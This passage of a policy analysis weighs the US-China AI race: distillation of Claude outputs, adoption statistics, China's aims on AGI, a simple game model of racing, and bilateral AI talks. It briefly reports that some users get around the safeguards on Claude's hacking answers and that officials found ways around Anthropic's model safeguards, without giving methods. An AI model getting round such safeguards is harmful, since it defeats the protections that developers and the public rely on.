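Distillation yields too little data to replace a model's initial training. If each of Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges produced 5,000 tokens, a generous assumption, the total would be 17 billion tokens, less than 0.1 per cent of a 20-trillion-token training text. Distillation could still matter a lot in the later stages of training, when developers use a much smaller set of examples to teach a model to reason, write code and use tools.

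The number of exchanges is also a poor predictor of how well a developer's model scores. MiniMax accounted for almost four-fifths of the exchanges that Anthropic counted and DeepSeek for only about 1 per cent, but Moonshot had the highest-scoring Chinese model the following month.

scaling01 tried to date the start of large-scale distillation by looking for a sudden acceleration. On the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese developers have improved faster than American ones since between August and October 2025, despite having less compute. The blogger does not trust this as an estimate, because other causes could produce the same pattern. Catching up may simply be easier than leading, the index may reward skills that developers can train for directly, and the comparison picks out the two fastest-growing Chinese companies.

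Hacking ability is a better test of whether a developer relied heavily on data collected from Claude. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that safeguards keep hacking answers out of that data. If so, a developer that relied heavily on it should lag much further behind in hacking than in general ability. Kimi K3 did in July, but GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro did not.

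Chinese developers thus closed most of the gap in a field where they had little to distil, about as fast as they did in other fields. This suggests that distillation shortens the lag by a few months at most. The test is imperfect because a model that learns general programming from Claude also gets better at finding software flaws, and some users get around the safeguards.

### Chinese innovations and their use in America

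Moonshot's description of K3 gives some idea of what Chinese developers add themselves. Standard language models compare each token with every earlier one, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. K3 uses a hybrid design, Kimi Delta Attention, that relies partly on linear attention. Linear attention keeps a running summary of the text, so the work grows only in proportion to length. According to Huang, training on ten times as much text takes ten times as much computation. With the standard method, comparing the tokens would take a hundred times as much. K3 also has 896 specialised sub-networks, or experts, and uses only 16 of them at a time.

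Moonshot says these and other structural changes make K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as its predecessor, K2. If Ho and colleagues are right that the industry's efficiency improves about sixfold a year, that gain equals roughly six months of progress. Huang also claims that a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training, lets a model learn as much from 20 trillion tokens as it would from 40 trillion with others. These are the company's own figures, and it has an interest in appearing original. But even if the true gains are half as large, Moonshot did not get them by copying Claude's answers, because a model's outputs do not reveal its internal design.

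American developers learn from this work too. Meta reportedly set up "war rooms" to reverse-engineer DeepSeek's techniques after R1 came out. In March 2026, Elon Musk, whose company develops the Grok models, publicly praised Moonshot's report on Attention Residuals, a method for passing information between a model's layers. Chinese developers publish many of their methods along with their models, whereas the leading American companies keep most of theirs secret and rarely say whose ideas they have used. More ideas therefore probably flow from China to the United States than the known examples suggest. Shared ideas also do less to undermine the American strategy of keeping China behind than they might seem to, because the side with more chips can make more use of them.

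### Making the delay longer

A country that wants a longer lead in months has to slow the copying. Closing one route may achieve little while others remain open. If a rival can match a model in five months through distillation and in six by working from published hints, ending all distillation adds only one month. Anthropic wants the United States to lead by 12 to 24 months, which is two to five times the gap when Kimi K3 was released.

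American companies have started by monitoring and screening their own customers. Anthropic has built systems that look for repetitive requests across many accounts, and it shares what it finds with other developers. It also checks applicants more strictly if they sign up as students, security researchers or start-ups, which inconveniences the honest majority of them. It is also trying to make Claude's outputs less useful for training without making them worse for customers, which is difficult because a clear, correct answer is useful both to customers and for training. OpenAI has fixed the flaw that exposed its models' reasoning. Hiding that reasoning protects it from rivals but also stops customers from checking how a model reached its answer.

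Anthropic also wants Congress to state clearly that unauthorised distillation is illegal. Developers everywhere distil models, so it is difficult to separate theft from standard industry practice (Fortune, 2026). A ban would have to target the false accounts and broken terms of service rather than distillation itself. The ban would be hard to enforce against companies in China, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has threatened sanctions.

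Developers can go further by restricting who can use a model. When Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners, competitors had few outputs to distil. They still learned from the announcement what was possible, and GLM-5.3 had comparable hacking skills about five months later. That lag was no longer than usual, although it might have been shorter if Anthropic had sold the model to everyone. The partners used those months well. Firefox's developers fixed more security flaws in one month with Mythos Preview than in all of 2025. But many organisations that needed the same protection had to wait, and Anthropic gave up sales that could have paid for more research.

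The US government tried a much blunter restriction on 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It ordered the company to block every foreign national from using them, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to be sure of complying, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company called the order disproportionate. *Anthropic Disables Top-Tier AI Models After US Order Limiting Foreign Access* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that Anthropic said the government had given it no specific details of the security concern.

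Keeping ahead of China was apparently not the order's main purpose. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reported that officials had found ways around the models' safeguards. The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June after a review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Even if the order had stopped all distillation of the two models while it lasted, it could have delayed Chinese developers by only about 18 days. It also cut off American customers and allies from the models for those 18 days, and denied Anthropic's foreign researchers a tool they could have used to build the next ones.

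## Who uses AI more, at home and in other countries

A country can lead in AI adoption, meaning how widely and deeply its people, firms and governments use AI, without having the best model. AI saves labour only when people use it, so a country with a weaker model can still gain more if it uses AI more widely. China leads in most surveys of AI users and in downloads of open-weight models. The United States earns far more from AI and has much more computing power per user.

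### Whether use matters more than the frontier

Suppose an American model saves $10 on each task it helps with, and a Chinese model saves $8. If American firms use AI for 30 of every 100 suitable tasks, they save $300. If Chinese firms use it for 50, they save $400, a third more, even though their model saves a fifth less per task.

Klaassen and McDonald (2026), in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, make a strong case for this view, drawing on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that deploying a technology widely usually brings larger gains than chasing ever-smaller improvements in it. They write that a model close to the frontier can greatly raise productivity in manufacturing, logistics, health care and finance once firms build it into their daily work. The technology specialist Alvin Graylin told DW that for 98 per cent of customers a difference of 1 or 2 per cent isn't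 worth paying 10 to 20 times more. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes Washington as betting on the frontier and Beijing as betting on deployment at scale.

When a task needs a minimum level of ability, wider use can't make up for a model that falls short. A model that can't find a flaw in a bank's software won't protect the bank from it, however many people use it. An opinion article in Asia Times says that adoption matters enormously, but that "it is adoption of something", which somebody still has to invent.

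Computing power also limits how much work a country can give to AI. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares AI systems to virtual employees, whose number depends on the available compute, and says the United States has roughly ten times as much compute as China. If both countries had the same number of users, each American user could have roughly ten times as much AI work done. This matters little for chatbots that answer in seconds but a lot for agents that work for hours.

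Better models attract users too. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) gives the example of South Korea. On a benchmark based on the country's university entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. The share of working-age Koreans using AI rose from 25.9 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 30.7 per cent in the second. By the second quarter of 2026 it was 40.6 per cent, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). Microsoft credits the models' better Korean, but also government policy and a craze for cartoon-style images made with ChatGPT.

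A country can use the best models without building them, however. The United Arab Emirates (70.1 per cent) and Singapore (64.3 per cent) top Microsoft's ranking mostly by adopting technology from elsewhere, while the United States is 21st with 33.0 per cent. Capability helps adoption, but other countries get much of the benefit of American capability.

### How many people use AI

Three sources that compare the two countries give very different results:

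| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Working-age people who used generative AI, first half of 2025 (Microsoft) | 15.4% | 26.3% |
| Survey respondents who use generative AI, 2026 (Japan's communications ministry) | 93.6% | 75.6% |
| Survey respondents who use AI at least weekly for personal purposes, 2026 (Morgan Stanley) | 80% | About 54% |
| Survey respondents who use AI at least weekly for work, 2026 (Morgan Stanley) | 77% | About 54% |

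Microsoft's figure for China, 15.4 per cent, is almost certainly too low. Microsoft starts from anonymous activity on more than a billion Windows devices and adjusts for the devices it cannot see, according to Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). China has about 970 million people of working age, so Microsoft's figure would mean about 150 million users. But the country already had about 249 million in December 2024, according to the Morgan Stanley research in 凤凰网's *大摩调查：中国C端AI消费画像大超预期* (2026).

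Microsoft's data on individual products point to the same problem. Microsoft put DeepSeek's share of the Chinese market at 89 per cent in late 2025. Yet in July 2026, DeepSeek had about 124 million monthly users, while ByteDance's Doubao had 399 million. The dates differ, but Microsoft's data probably miss much of the AI use on phones in China. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that Microsoft's coverage is limited in parts of China.

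The surveys, by contrast, overstate AI use in China. Morgan Stanley puts the number of Chinese users at 602 million in December 2025, or about 43 per cent of the population. A survey in which 80 or 90 per cent of respondents use AI must therefore lean heavily towards people who are already online. S&P Global (2026), which found 89 per cent use in China, surveyed only online adults.

American results have the same bias. DoNews' *美民调：近半数美国人使用AI聊天机器人，超六成担忧发展过快* (2026) reports a June 2026 Pew Research Center poll in which 49 per cent of Americans said they use AI chatbots, far below the Japanese ministry's 75.6 per cent. For work, Gallup found in February that 28 per cent of employees used AI at least a few times a week, about half Morgan Stanley's figure for weekly use. Gallup's poll had 23,717 respondents, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026).

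The fairest available comparison is therefore between China's 602 million users and Pew's 49 per cent. If nearly all the Chinese users were adults, they would be a little over half of Chinese adults. The two countries would then be about level across their whole populations, with China well ahead among people who are regularly online. The comparison is still rough, because Pew asked about chatbots, while many Chinese people use AI inside shopping, payment and messaging apps without opening a chatbot.

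The evidence is clearer on growth than on which country uses AI more. The number of Chinese users more than doubled in 2025, while the American share in Pew's polls rose much more slowly, from 33 per cent in 2024 to 49 per cent in 2026. Stanford's *AI Index* doesn't settle which country uses AI more, because the American figures that The Next Web (2026) quotes from it, 28.3 per cent and 24th place, are the same as Microsoft's for late 2025.

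*61% vs. 26%* (Tian, 2026), an opinion article that the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN published on 21 September, presents another pair of numbers as "the number behind the real US-China AI divide". It is unclear from the headline what the question was or which country has which number. The lower figure is close to Microsoft's 26.3 per cent for the United States in early 2025, but Microsoft's figure for China was 15.4 per cent, so the pair did not come from there. The pair doesn't match the Japanese or Morgan Stanley surveys either. The original survey remains unidentified, and the comparison can't be used as evidence of adoption until it is clear what the numbers measure.

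Lau and Nugroho write in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that no standardised global data yet exist on how people think about AI. In 2026, Gallup is asking people in more than 140 countries the same questions about their awareness of AI, their use of it and their attitudes towards it.

### How deeply people and firms use it

China's advantage shrinks when we compare how often people use AI. 观察者网's *日本总务省报告：AI使用率翻倍，但与中国差距悬殊* (2026) reports that the Japanese ministry found near-daily use of 47.9 per cent in the United States and 42.5 per cent in China. These appear to be shares of AI users rather than of everyone surveyed, because Japan's figure for weekly use (about 65 per cent) is higher than its figure for any use (58.8 per cent). If so, China still has a small lead in near-daily use among all respondents, at about 40 per cent compared with about 36 per cent in the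 United States.

Citi's *AI Transition* (2026) calls chatbot adoption in China broad but shallow. Morgan Stanley says the most common Chinese uses need little or moderate computing power, and a fast, convenient and "good enough" model meets most consumers' needs. Some people are trying more demanding tools. Fortune (2026) quotes a human resources manager who feared falling behind and so hoped such a tool would find and screen job applicants for her.

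Morgan Stanley attributes the high rate of use to Chinese companies putting AI directly into apps that people already have, charging nothing for it and earning money from the purchases that follow. Klaassen and McDonald emphasise trust, citing a survey in which 72 per cent of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32 per cent in the United States. But trust can't be the whole explanation, because Western Europeans trust AI about as little as Americans do, according to Microsoft, which cites the same survey, yet France, Ireland and Norway all have much higher rates of use than the United States.

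Firms show a similar pattern. The Japanese ministry found that 95.4 per cent of Chinese companies planned to use generative AI, either actively or under certain conditions, compared with more than 80 per cent of American ones. In 2024, Reuters' *China leads world in generative AI adoption, underscoring country's progress* reported that 83 per cent of Chinese and 65 per cent of American decision-makers in a survey of 1,600 used generative AI. China led both times, but the questions differ too much to show whether its lead has changed. Firms that plan to use AI also may not have put it to work yet. Klaassen and McDonald say only 40 per cent of American and European firms have built AI into their workflows.

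American firms seem to spend more on AI. China International Capital Corporation, a Chinese investment bank, found that foreign makers of AI agents had about ten times the orders and revenue of Chinese ones in 2024 and 2025. Shen reports that the bank attributed the gap to foreign clients' larger technology budgets and better digital infrastructure. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* adds that relatively few Chinese firms use cloud computing, which makes it harder to install and upgrade AI across a large organisation.

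There is not yet evidence of broad profit gains from AI in either country. Klaassen and McDonald cite a finding that 95 per cent of American AI deployments had no measurable effect on profit or loss, and treat this as a Western weakness. But PwC's *Empowered by Intelligence, Bound for Innovation* (2026), the China edition of a survey of 1,217 companies worldwide, also finds that intense adoption has not brought many firms measurable returns.

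### AI Plus

The Chinese government has made adoption an explicit goal. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, Chan (2026) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that China's AI Plus initiative aims to build AI into manufacturing, health care, drug discovery, scientific research, education and government services. In August 2025, China's State Council set a target for the adoption rate of new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030.

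A person with a new phone that has an AI assistant could count towards that target, and so could a factory that uses an agent to do its scheduling, so the country could reach 70 per cent mainly through phone sales. Outside surveys show that many Chinese people use AI and that many firms intend to, but they do not measure whether the initiative caused this or how much more a factory or clinic produces as a result.

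Industrial robots are easier to count. Klaassen and McDonald report that China deploys more of them than the rest of the world combined. This is partly because China has about 105 million manufacturing workers, compared with 13 million in the United States, but China has also passed Germany and Japan in robots per worker. Most industrial robots repeat programmed movements and don't need advanced AI, so the robot count is good evidence that Chinese factories are used to automation but weaker evidence that they already use AI.

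The Chinese government is also funding "embodied AI", which is AI that controls robots and other machines. Chan says it is a priority in the latest Five-Year Plan and a key target of a new $138 billion investment fund. The Chinese company Unitree made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. American companies still lead in self-driving cars and in the models that control robots, but Chan doubts that they can match China's supply chain for making the machines in large numbers.

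For public services, the evidence is mostly examples. Klaassen and McDonald list 18 fully automated port terminals, with 27 more under construction, and 260 hospitals using DeepSeek. The hospitals are in nearly every province but make up less than 1 per cent of Chinese hospitals. They also say the virtual doctors at Tsinghua University's Agent Hospital treat thousands of patients a day with 93 per cent accuracy. Agent Hospital began as a simulation in which AI characters played both patients and doctors, and the 93 per cent comes from exam questions. None of these examples has an American counterpart measured in the same way, so they do not show which government uses AI more.

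### Chinese models abroad

Chan reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and that developers have built more new models from Chinese models than from American ones. Alibaba's Qwen has replaced Meta's Llama as the most popular family. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000 per cent since January, although from a low base.

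Download counts are a poor measure of use. A company can serve a million customers from a single download, and an automated testing system may download the same model every day without serving anyone. Users of closed models never download them, so the counts leave out the best American products. Models built from Chinese ones are better evidence, because someone had to do some work to make them.

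Data from routing services come closer to measuring use. OpenRouter, for example, lets developers use many companies' models through one account and publishes how many tokens each model handles. By its figures, Chinese open-weight models handled about 1 per cent of weekly tokens in late 2024 and nearly 30 per cent in some weeks of 2025. In September 2026, China Daily made a much bigger claim in the headline *Chinese models lead in weekly global AI usage* (2026).

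No one has a complete count of AI use worldwide, and routing services handle only a small part of it. They attract developers who compare prices and often switch models. Large companies tend to buy directly from a model's developer or through a cloud provider, and people who use ChatGPT or Doubao do not go through a router. Counting tokens also overstates the use of models that write at length, such as Kimi K3.

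Token counts are an even worse guide to revenue. If Chinese models handled 60 per cent of a market's tokens at $1 per million, and American models handled the other 40 per cent at $10 per million, the Chinese developers would earn $60 for every 100 million tokens and the American ones $400. The Chinese developers would receive only 13 per cent of the revenue despite their lead in tokens.

The United States is well ahead in revenue. Chan attributes this to American companies keeping their best models closed and charging for access. Chinese consumer apps have many users but earn little from them directly. Morgan Stanley expects the Chinese consumer market to be worth about 294 billion yuan (roughly $40 billion) in 2030, with merchants paying about 99 per cent of it through advertising and sales commissions. Revenue matters to the race argument because it pays for the next generation of models.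 Chan expected the four largest American cloud companies to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion over three years.

### Poorer countries and the role of price

Whether people in other countries use American or Chinese AI depends heavily on what they can get. According to Microsoft, DeepSeek had 56 per cent of the market in Belarus, 49 per cent in Cuba and 43 per cent in Russia in late 2025. American services face restrictions in these countries, so DeepSeek had less competition. DeepSeek use in Africa was two to four times as high as in other regions. African users can generally reach American services, but DeepSeek's chatbot is free and needs no credit card, and Huawei helped promote it through local partnerships.

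Chinese models do not lead everywhere in the developing world. S&P Global found that ChatGPT and Gemini are the most popular tools in India, as well as in South Korea, even though both countries have domestic alternatives. Most people in poorer countries have not yet chosen a tool, since only 16.2 per cent of working-age people in the Global South used AI in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 28.8 per cent in the Global North. The gap has grown from 9.8 to 12.6 percentage points in about a year.

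Chinese models are also winning customers in rich countries on price. Airbnb's chief executive has praised Qwen as fast, capable and cheap, and Chan says the company relies heavily on it for customer service. But Chinese models aren't always cheaper. In 2025, CAISI found that one American model cost 35 per cent less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. Its 2026 tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro gave a mixed result. Graylin's claim that Chinese models cost a tenth as much applies to the most expensive American models, and buyers with simpler needs can often find a small American model at a competitive price. The Chinese price advantage is more secure when a model is free to download, because a company with its own computers pays only to run it.

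The Trump administration is trying to respond. On the day it published the Action Plan, it ordered the Commerce Department to set up an American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies can propose complete packages of chips, models and applications for foreign buyers, with federal help in financing them. These packages suit governments and large companies that want data centres, but they do much less for a student in Nairobi or a start-up in Jakarta, who can already use a free Chinese model.

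The Action Plan also acknowledges the shortage of good American open-weight models. Chan suggests paying American developers to make more of them. Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Amazon already release some, but the best Chinese open model is still ahead of theirs.

The two export strategies create different kinds of dependence. A foreign company that runs Qwen on its own computers pays Alibaba nothing and can keep using the model whatever Beijing decides. A customer of a closed American model depends on continued access, as foreign users of Claude Fable 5 discovered in June 2026. American exports therefore bring more money and leverage, but that leverage gives foreign buyers a reason to keep a Chinese model in reserve. Chinese cloud companies, which are expanding in emerging markets, could gain similar leverage over their customers. Free chatbots give their makers much less leverage, because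 users can easily switch between them. In Morgan Stanley's survey, 64 per cent of the Chinese users used at least five AI tools.

In May 2025, Recorded Future judged that China trailed the United States or did not clearly lead it in every area it examined, including the spread of the technology. By late 2026, that was no longer true of adoption:

| Measure | Who leads | Direction of the gap |
|---|---|---|
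| Share of the whole population using AI | About level | Towards China |
| Share of online adults using AI | China | Probably towards China |
| Near-daily use | United States among users; China slightly among all respondents | Unknown |
| Firms using or planning to use AI | China | Unclear, because surveys differ |
| Spending by firms on AI agents | United States, by about ten to one in 2024–25 | Unknown |
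| Industrial robots | China | Towards China |
| AI in government services | No comparable figures | Unknown |
| Downloads of open-weight models | China | Towards China, which has overtaken |
| Tokens on routing services | China, according to state media | Towards China |
| Revenue from models | United States, by a wide margin | Unclear |
| Users in India and South Korea | United States | Unknown |
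| Users in Africa | No reliable total; DeepSeek unusually strong | Towards China in 2025 |

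## Whether China is running the same race

China wants to lead the world in AI, but there is little public evidence that its government is trying to reach AGI or superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) before the United States does. Some Chinese companies name AGI as their goal. The second premise of the race argument, that China is trying to take the lead, is therefore true of Chinese industry and of Beijing's general ambitions, but probably false if it means a national effort to reach AGI first.

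### Who in China wants what

Chinese leaders' stated goals for AI are mostly economic. Chan told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are aiming for a general-purpose technology that will speed up many industries and services, not for AGI. According to Transformer, the national adoption programme, AI Plus, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. China's main economic planning body, the National Development and Reform Commission, has compared AI to the steam engine, the internet and electricity, which benefits a country through wide use, regardless of who generated it first.

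*China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, a 2025 article by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the researcher Kristy Loke, reports that most of Beijing's influential advisers doubted AGI was close. They thought existing methods were promising but probably not enough to reach it. AI has improved a great deal since then, so some of them may have changed their minds. Chan says the armed forces and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack and defence, but much of that work doesn't require AGI.

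Company leaders are more ambitious. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai's GLM models) have said they want to build AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Bloomberg report that Alibaba's chief executive had made AGI the company's primary objective. The three companies have much smaller budgets than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion by early 2026, including from its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

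Chinese speakers also don't always mean the same thing by AGI. The usual Chinese term translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests wide usefulness more than a rival to the human mind. Zhu Songchun runs a Beijing institute with the term in its name, but he doubts that larger language models will lead to AGI. He and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, think a true AGI would need a body.

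### Signs of a race

Official language has moved slightly towards AGI. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top policymaking group, called for attention to general AI in April 2023. AI Plus did not mention it in August 2025, but the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 commits the country to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer considers this wording cautious and sees no commitment to a particular approach. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing, but they cite an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence.

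The government is also spending heavily, most of all on chips. Chan compares its programme for a self-sufficient chip industry to the Manhattan Project, and the government promises "extraordinary measures" in its Five-Year Plan to overcome American controls. Chinese chipmakers aim to increase their output of advanced chips fivefold within one to two years. In early 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear they would reveal secrets.

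None of this proves that Beijing is racing to AGI. China would need more chips whether it wanted to train an AGI or put AI in every factory and hospital, and a government may guard commercial secrets in any industry it values.

### Ó hÉigeartaigh's thesis and the replies to it

Ó hÉigeartaigh blames Americans for the mismatch between Chinese policy and American fears. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He and Loke accept that there is a race to AGI, but say American companies are running it against each other and using the threat of Chinese AGI to justify it.

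The public record supports Ó hÉigeartaigh on the story's origins. But the sources behind the thesis are not fully independent of one another. He co-wrote the research paper on which Transformer based its history of the slogan, and Rendall and colleagues rely on both that paper and his chapter. Chan's testimony therefore matters more. It doesn't support the claim about who invented the race, but it does support the claim about what Chinese policymakers want.

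The Chinese government could be planning a race without announcing it, but a project on the necessary scale would be hard to hide. China is short of advanced chips, so the state would have to take many of them from companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, whose customers would notice. Transformer reports no concerted move to centralise computing power.

A better reply is that Beijing's intentions may not matter much. If DeepSeek or Moonshot built AGI for commercial reasons, the Communist Party would still govern the country that had it. Much of the second premise therefore still holds, since Chinese developers are only months behind. But this reply also weakens the case for haste. Chinese developers learn a lot from American advances, so if no state programme is pushing them ahead, a slower American pace would probably slow them somewhat too.

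Beijing's aims could also change. Ó hÉigeartaigh himself finds it plausible that AI will at some point let the leading country make its advantage permanent. If Chinese leaders came to believe this point was near, they would have a strong reason to start racing.

### Evidence that would tell the two readings apart

Much of what Chinese companies do fits either reading. A developer with few chips has to make its models efficient whether it wants AGI or more customers, and Chan attributes the Chinese focus on efficiency and adoption to both shortages and government priorities. More can be learned from choices that would be costly for a government in a hurry:

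| Choice | A sprint to AGI | Mainly economic use | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce chips | Concentrate them in one state project | Leave them with many companies | No known state project |
| American chips on offer | Buy as many as possible | Accept a delay to help domestic chipmakers | Beijing blocked most H200 purchases |
| Best models | Keep them secret | Let companies publish them | Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro |
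| State targets | A level of capability by a date | A level of adoption by a date | Adoption targets for 2027 and 2030 |
| Leading researchers | Restrict their travel and publications | Few restrictions | Some reported travel warnings, but open publication |

China's refusal of the H200s is the strongest evidence, because a government that expected AGI within two or three years would be unlikely to turn away chips better than its own. It might do so if it expected the contest to last 20 years and wanted to build up its own chip industry first. So this evidence counts strongly against a race to reach AGI within a few years, but only weakly against a longer one. This assessment would change if the state took over the largest data centres, if the leading Chinese companies stopped releasing their best models, or if Beijing let them buy every American chip on offer.

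The United States isn't acting like a government fully committed to a race either. Rendall and colleagues point out that such a government would not have let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China.

### How belief in a race can create one

Two governments can end up racing even if both would prefer not to. Suppose each government values the possible outcomes like this, on an invented scale:

- 4 if both hold back
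- 3 if it races alone
- 2 if both race
- 0 if only the other side races

Suppose one government believes there is a probability p that the other is holding back. Holding back is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so holding back is better only if p is above two-thirds. A government that is 80 per cent confident in its rival's restraint will hold back. If alarming reports cut its confidence to 60 per cent, it will race even though the rival has done nothing new, and the rival then has a good reason to race too.

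The result depends on what the governments want. If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, racing is the better choice at every value of p, and better information about the other side would not change that choice. The claim that American rhetoric could create a race therefore assumes that both governments would rather hold back together than win. It is uncertain whether Washington would. In September 2026 Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

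Some evidence suggests that each side reacts to the other in this way. Chan says American controls under Trump and then Biden pushed Beijing to put chip self-sufficiency first. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect in which tougher American measures lead a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan. Transformer reports that when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai complained that its opening line on global dominance made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. This is one person's remark, but it shows how the rhetoric could weaken the Chinese officials and scientists most likely to support restraint.

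The "missile gap" of the late 1950s is the classic case of a mistaken estimate that shaped American policy. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, US intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. By September 1961, American spy satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, and the intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, fewer than the United States had. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Many historians think Soviet inferiority was one of Nikita Khrushchev's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba in 1962.

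The comparison with AI is imperfect. Kennedy thought the United States was falling behind, whereas most people who warn of an AI race know it is ahead, and public tests show roughly by how much. The dispute over China is about its intentions, so satellite photographs cannot settle it. Khrushchev encouraged the American mistake by boasting about missiles he did not have, while Beijing tends to play down any race. Missiles also had no civilian customers, but AI does, so companies in both countries would keep improving it for profit even if everyone agreed that Beijing was not racing.

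### What Beijing asks for and what the talks have produced

Beijing says it wants international cooperation on AI and common technical standards. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation and presented a global action plan for AI governance, which calls for AI that is safe, reliable, controllable and fair. The Wire China reports that Chinese experts had set up a government-supported counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes earlier that year. When American executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman responded by appealing for "open and inclusive development" (quoted in Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*).

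These positions also serve China's interests. A country under export controls gains if others accept that technology should be open to all, and that message appeals to poorer countries. The proposals are therefore weak evidence of restraint. Plans written for China's own ministries and local governments are better evidence of its aims, because they require officials to spend money and meet targets.

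Official talks with the United States have had modest results. The two governments held their first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls it a mismatch because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says China saw the dialogue as a way to steady the whole relationship, while the Americans treated it as a specialised channel for managing security risks.

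In Lima later that year, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel lapsed when Trump took office, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Xiao (2026) complained in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that more than two years had passed without official AI talks, even as incidents involving frontier models multiplied.

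Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart talks on AI. Officials held the first new session in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments set up a regular dialogue and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the public statements a week later still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

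The most important new understanding came from the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent announced the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of the agreement that he gave in the same interview. In one, humans take part in "any military decisions" the technology makes, while in the other, nobody launches a "major military operation" without a human being involved. The second is much weaker, since it would let AI choose targets on its own once a person had approved the operation. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

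American accounts of what China has accepted also need checking against Chinese ones. After the September summit, the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese government's own statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), used "AI" throughout its account of the agreement. The difference is trivial in itself, but both governments described the dialogue and the incident channel, which makes those commitments more credible than a promise only one side has described.

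An earlier agreement gives some idea of how long such promises last. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets through hacking for commercial gain. Chinese intrusions fell for a time, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. The United States could look for intruders in its companies' networks, but neither government has a comparable way to see whether the other's commanders left a decision to an AI system. The incident channel will be easier to judge, because when a serious AI accident in one country becomes public, the other government will know whether it received a warning.

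## How a lead in AI is supposed to become national power

The race argument's first premise is that a lead in AI brings great economic and military power. Some advocates expect AI that improves itself to turn a lead of months into dominance over every rival. Others expect better AI to strengthen a country's armed forces, intelligence services and industry gradually, as earlier technologies did. A gradual advantage is much more plausible, but it would not let either the United States or China dictate to a nuclear-armed rival.

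### From a better model to dominance

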